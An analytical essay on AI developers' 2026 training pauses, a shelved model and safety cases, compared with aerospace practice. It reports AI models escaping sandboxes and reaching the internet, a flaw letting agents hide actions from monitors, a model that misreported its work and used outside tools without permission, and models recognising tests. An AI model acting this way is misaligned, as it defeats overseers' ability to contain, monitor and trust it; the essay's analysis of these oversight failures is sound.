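OpenAI first paused training in August 2026. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company stopped some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, for models that OpenAI was preparing to release.

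OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their sandboxes, and some succeeded. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, disconnected training from the internet, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed on October 1.

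Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

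#### The model OpenAI shelved

In late September, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. He said it was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base.

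The cancellation is the best evidence against the idea that OpenAI always puts its release dates first, because the company had a finished model and a planned date but still acted on a test result. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Customers don't want a model that misreports its own work, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to cancel, which makes this a less demanding test than it first appears. We still don't know what OpenAI would do if its safety staff were worried about a model that customers wanted.

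#### Anthropic's delay

In August, Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The following month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to improve AI more slowly (Amodei, 2026).

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, which was meant to give the company time to improve its security and its models' alignment with human intentions. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100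 others.

Anthropic may extend the delay to pre-training its next AI model if its safeguards are not good enough in January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It is also trying out a rule that bars using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable until 14 days after the new model's training ends. Safety and security research is exempt.

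Critics have asked how anyone could verify the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and that the company decides for itself when it is ready. Anthropic also kept releasing products that autumn, shortly before its shares began trading. But Tech Trenches accepts that the delay probably happened, because Anthropic mentioned it in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

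A six-week delay is substantial in this industry. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest competitor, the delay would use up about half its lead. It also shows that a company can hold back without a binding pledge, though a company that has promised nothing can change its mind more easily.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had also delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. But he did not think the whole industry needed to slow down.

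All these decisions slowed the companies down, and most of them followed an incident or a bad test result. They are good evidence that AI developers will stop when they can see a problem. A safeguard against something that hasn't happened yet is a harder case, and Anthropic's delay is the main example.

### How AI development compares with hardware projects

| Point of comparison | Aircraft and spacecraft | AI models |
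|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Weight, budget and delivery date | Release date and computing capacity |
| Design freeze | Drawings, tools and parts become fixed in stages | The model can change until release and afterwards |
| Restoring a safeguard | Often takes years | Can take minutes if the developer runs the model, but may be impossible if others have copies |
| Failure rates | Well known for many parts, poorly known for new vehicles | Mostly unknown, and each new model needs new evidence |
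| Investigator | Often a public body | Usually the developer, sometimes with outside reviewers |

#### The limit

Unlike the weight a rocket can lift, an AI release date is a choice, and the developer can change it by announcing a new one. The date feels fixed because competitors may release something better during a delay. Computing capacity is a harder limit in the short term, because a developer can't build a data center in a month.

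A limit that depends on competitors is easier to relax if they all relax it together. OpenAI said that its pause hurt its competitive position, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. It has proposed shared standards that would let companies keep improving their models without putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal leaves open who would enforce the standards. An agreement of this kind could not have reduced the F-35's weight, although the Air Force negotiated a higher weight limit for the F-22.

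#### The design freeze

Aircraft designers cut safeguards late in a project partly because they can no longer change most of the aircraft. Developers can keep changing an AI model until the day they release it, so they are less likely to be left with only a few parts they can remove.

Suppose a developer plans a 26-week project that ends with four weeks of safety tests, and training finishes two weeks late. The project is only 8 percent behind schedule, but if the release date doesn't move, the testers lose half their time. They couldn't have run these tests earlier, because the finished model didn't exist yet.

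Testers can start on an unfinished version of a model, but the released version may differ from the one they tested. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had sometimes tested unfinished versions, and OpenAI replied that they were basically identical to the released ones. NASA had a similar problem when it reviewed a version of Orion that its engineers were already replacing. A small change is also harder to assess in a model than in a bracket, because engineers can usually work out which other parts the bracket touches. GPT-6.1 Astra was an update to a model less than a month old, and it behaved worse than that model in two important ways.

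#### Restoring a safeguard after release

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can quickly turn a filter back on, so "we can add it later" is a much better argument for removing an AI filter than for removing a fuel valve.

The argument fails if the developer no longer controls the model. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, the developer can't make them install a filter or stop them from removing one. The same is true if someone steals the weights, which is one reason Anthropic gave for its delay. A developer also can't undo an attack that its model has carried out. A company that skips a test can run it after release, but its customers are exposed to the risk until then.

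#### Failure rates

AI developers can test a model repeatedly and count the failures, as engineers do with a valve, but the results go out of date when the developers change the model. Suppose a model tries to escape a sandbox 1,000 times and never succeeds. By the rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb for events that never occur in a sample, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. At that rate, about 300 of every 100,000 similar attempts during training would succeed. A more capable model might also find an escape route that the earlier one missed.

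Some models can also recognize a test and behave differently during it. The closest engineering example is probably the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, which detected emissions tests and made the engines run more cleanly during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas an AI model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it. In both cases, a good test result may be weak evidence of how the car or model behaves in ordinary use.

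#### Who investigates

The National Transportation Safety Board investigated Uber's fatal crash and could examine decisions the company would have preferred to leave unexamined. AI has no established equivalent investigator. OpenAI has been reviewing its own models' activity since the Hugging Face attack, and has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. METR and Redwood can publish their findings but, like the Pentagon's test office, they apparently can't make anyone act on them.

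State attorneys general may have more power over OpenAI. They obtained commitments on safety and security decisions when the company restructured, and its nonprofit parent kept full control over those decisions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors the restructuring. The group argues that the nonprofit must answer for how OpenAI handled the July attack, including how soon the company resumed training after only a partial fix.

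Amodei wants Congress to go further and require tests by a government agency or licensed outside testers. Regulators could then block a release, or even training inside the company, if the risk was unacceptable. This power would be closer to the FAA's power to refuse approval than to anything AI developers face now.

### Is aerospace the right model for AI?

David Robinson, who helped write OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and resigned in the autumn of 2026, argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should operate like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of backups and slow, careful planning, so that one human mistake can't lead to disaster. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports that he particularly objected to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems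 appear. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson also thinks AI developers have far less redundancy than the nuclear industry, although losing control of an AI system could do more harm than any single meltdown. His argument doesn't depend on a technical resemblance between AI models and reactors, because people in both industries get tired, make mistakes and want to meet deadlines.

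OpenAI has given a reason to doubt the comparison with engineering. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says it is hard to make safety arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected complexity emerges at each new level of ability. An aircraft designer can usually say what a wing is for and which loads it must carry, but AI developers often discover what a model can do after they have trained it.

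The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) for a different reason, which is that whether a model's output is harmful depends largely on who is using it and why. A request for a persuasive email may come from a salesperson or a scammer, and the model often can't tell which. On this view, testing a model by itself reveals less about its safety than testing an aircraft does.

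AI is also developing faster than aviation did. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in about four years, AI models went from struggling to write a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Aviation's rules developed over many decades, after many crashes. An AI model might be out of use before a regulator had gathered comparable experience with it.

These objections are good reasons not to copy aviation's numbers, since a developer that claims a one-in-a-billion failure rate for an AI model is almost certainly guessing. But they don't weaken Robinson's case for more backups and more time, because engineers need more of both when they know less about how a system fails. Narayanan and Kapoor's point also applies better to scams than to a model that breaks out of its own test environment, which involves no deceptive customer.

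### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Unlike a checklist, it requires the developer to explain why passing the tests would mean the system is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use safety cases in decisions about both training and releasing a model.

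Suppose a company wants to show that a model in training won't attack outside computers. It might argue that the sandbox would stop almost every attempt, that a monitor would detect the rest, and that staff would shut down the run in time. It would need evidence for each claim, such as records of attempted escapes and timed shutdown drills.

If the sandbox fails on 1 attempt in 1,000, the monitor catches 95 percent of escapes, and staff act in time on 90 percent of those, the model does harm on about 1 attempt in 7,000. But if the flaw that opens the sandbox also disables the monitor, the model does harm on 1 attempt in 1,000. A good safety case would have to address that possibility, which is plausible given the weakness METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitoring.

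Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), describe four kinds of argument a developer could use:

- The model is not capable of causing a catastrophe.
- It might be capable, but outside controls would stop it.
- It could get past the controls, but it is trustworthy enough not to.
- Trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe.

The first kind of argument is the easiest to test, but it stops working as models improve. The sandbox example is the second kind. The third needs evidence about how a model behaves when it detects no monitoring, which is hard to get if the model can recognize tests.

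#### How safety cases have failed

Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. Safety cases have not always worked. In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft with a recent safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case's writers had missed the hazard, partly because everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe.

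Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, warned in 2011 that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She thought they should try to show that it is unsafe instead.

#### OpenAI's proposal

On September 28, 2026, during its second pause, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases a goal that it was still working toward. The main steps, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, are these:

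1. The company writes a case covering the model's alignment, its containment and the monitoring of the run.
2. Another employee writes a dissent, looking for holes in the case and giving a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
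4. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
5. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts its plan for pausing all affected runs.

The dissent is a sensible answer to Leveson's objection. The last step would have helped the F-22, whose designers canceled one oxygen backup without revisiting the decision that had relied on it. OpenAI also wants to hold senior leaders directly responsible for the safety case and count safety in performance reviews, which would give those leaders a personal reason to care about safety as well as the release date.

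The vetoes could matter most. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an earlier version of the policy, argued that a veto for safety staff would have prevented the Challenger launch, because the engineers there could only advise. It added that a company can easily ignore such a rule if it isn't committed to it. In 2006, NASA's Administrator launched Discovery despite two "no-go" votes, either of which would have been enough to stop the launch under OpenAI's proposed rule.

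However, all the named veto holders are company executives, and a research head may well be responsible for the schedule. The design still works if just one of them is willing to say no, but nobody outside the company has a vote. Thezvi's newsletter recommends extending the veto to the board and members of the technical staff. It also recommends that OpenAI count an attempt at misbehavior as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Those incident records would be similar to the activation records that show whether a backup is really "never needed".

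By November 18, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to the public. It acknowledged that these requirements slowed its releases. This is the company's own account, which is good evidence of what the rules are but weaker evidence of how strictly the company applies them.

How a company treats employees who disagree may be a better indication. News emerged on October 1 that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. It accused them of sharing sensitive information, including with an outside review group, without following the proper procedures. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that the researchers told the board they had acted within their duties and called their dismissal terrible for those who stayed. OpenAI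 denied firing people for raising concerns. The public facts don't settle who is right, but employees who believe the researchers' version may be reluctant to write a candid dissent.
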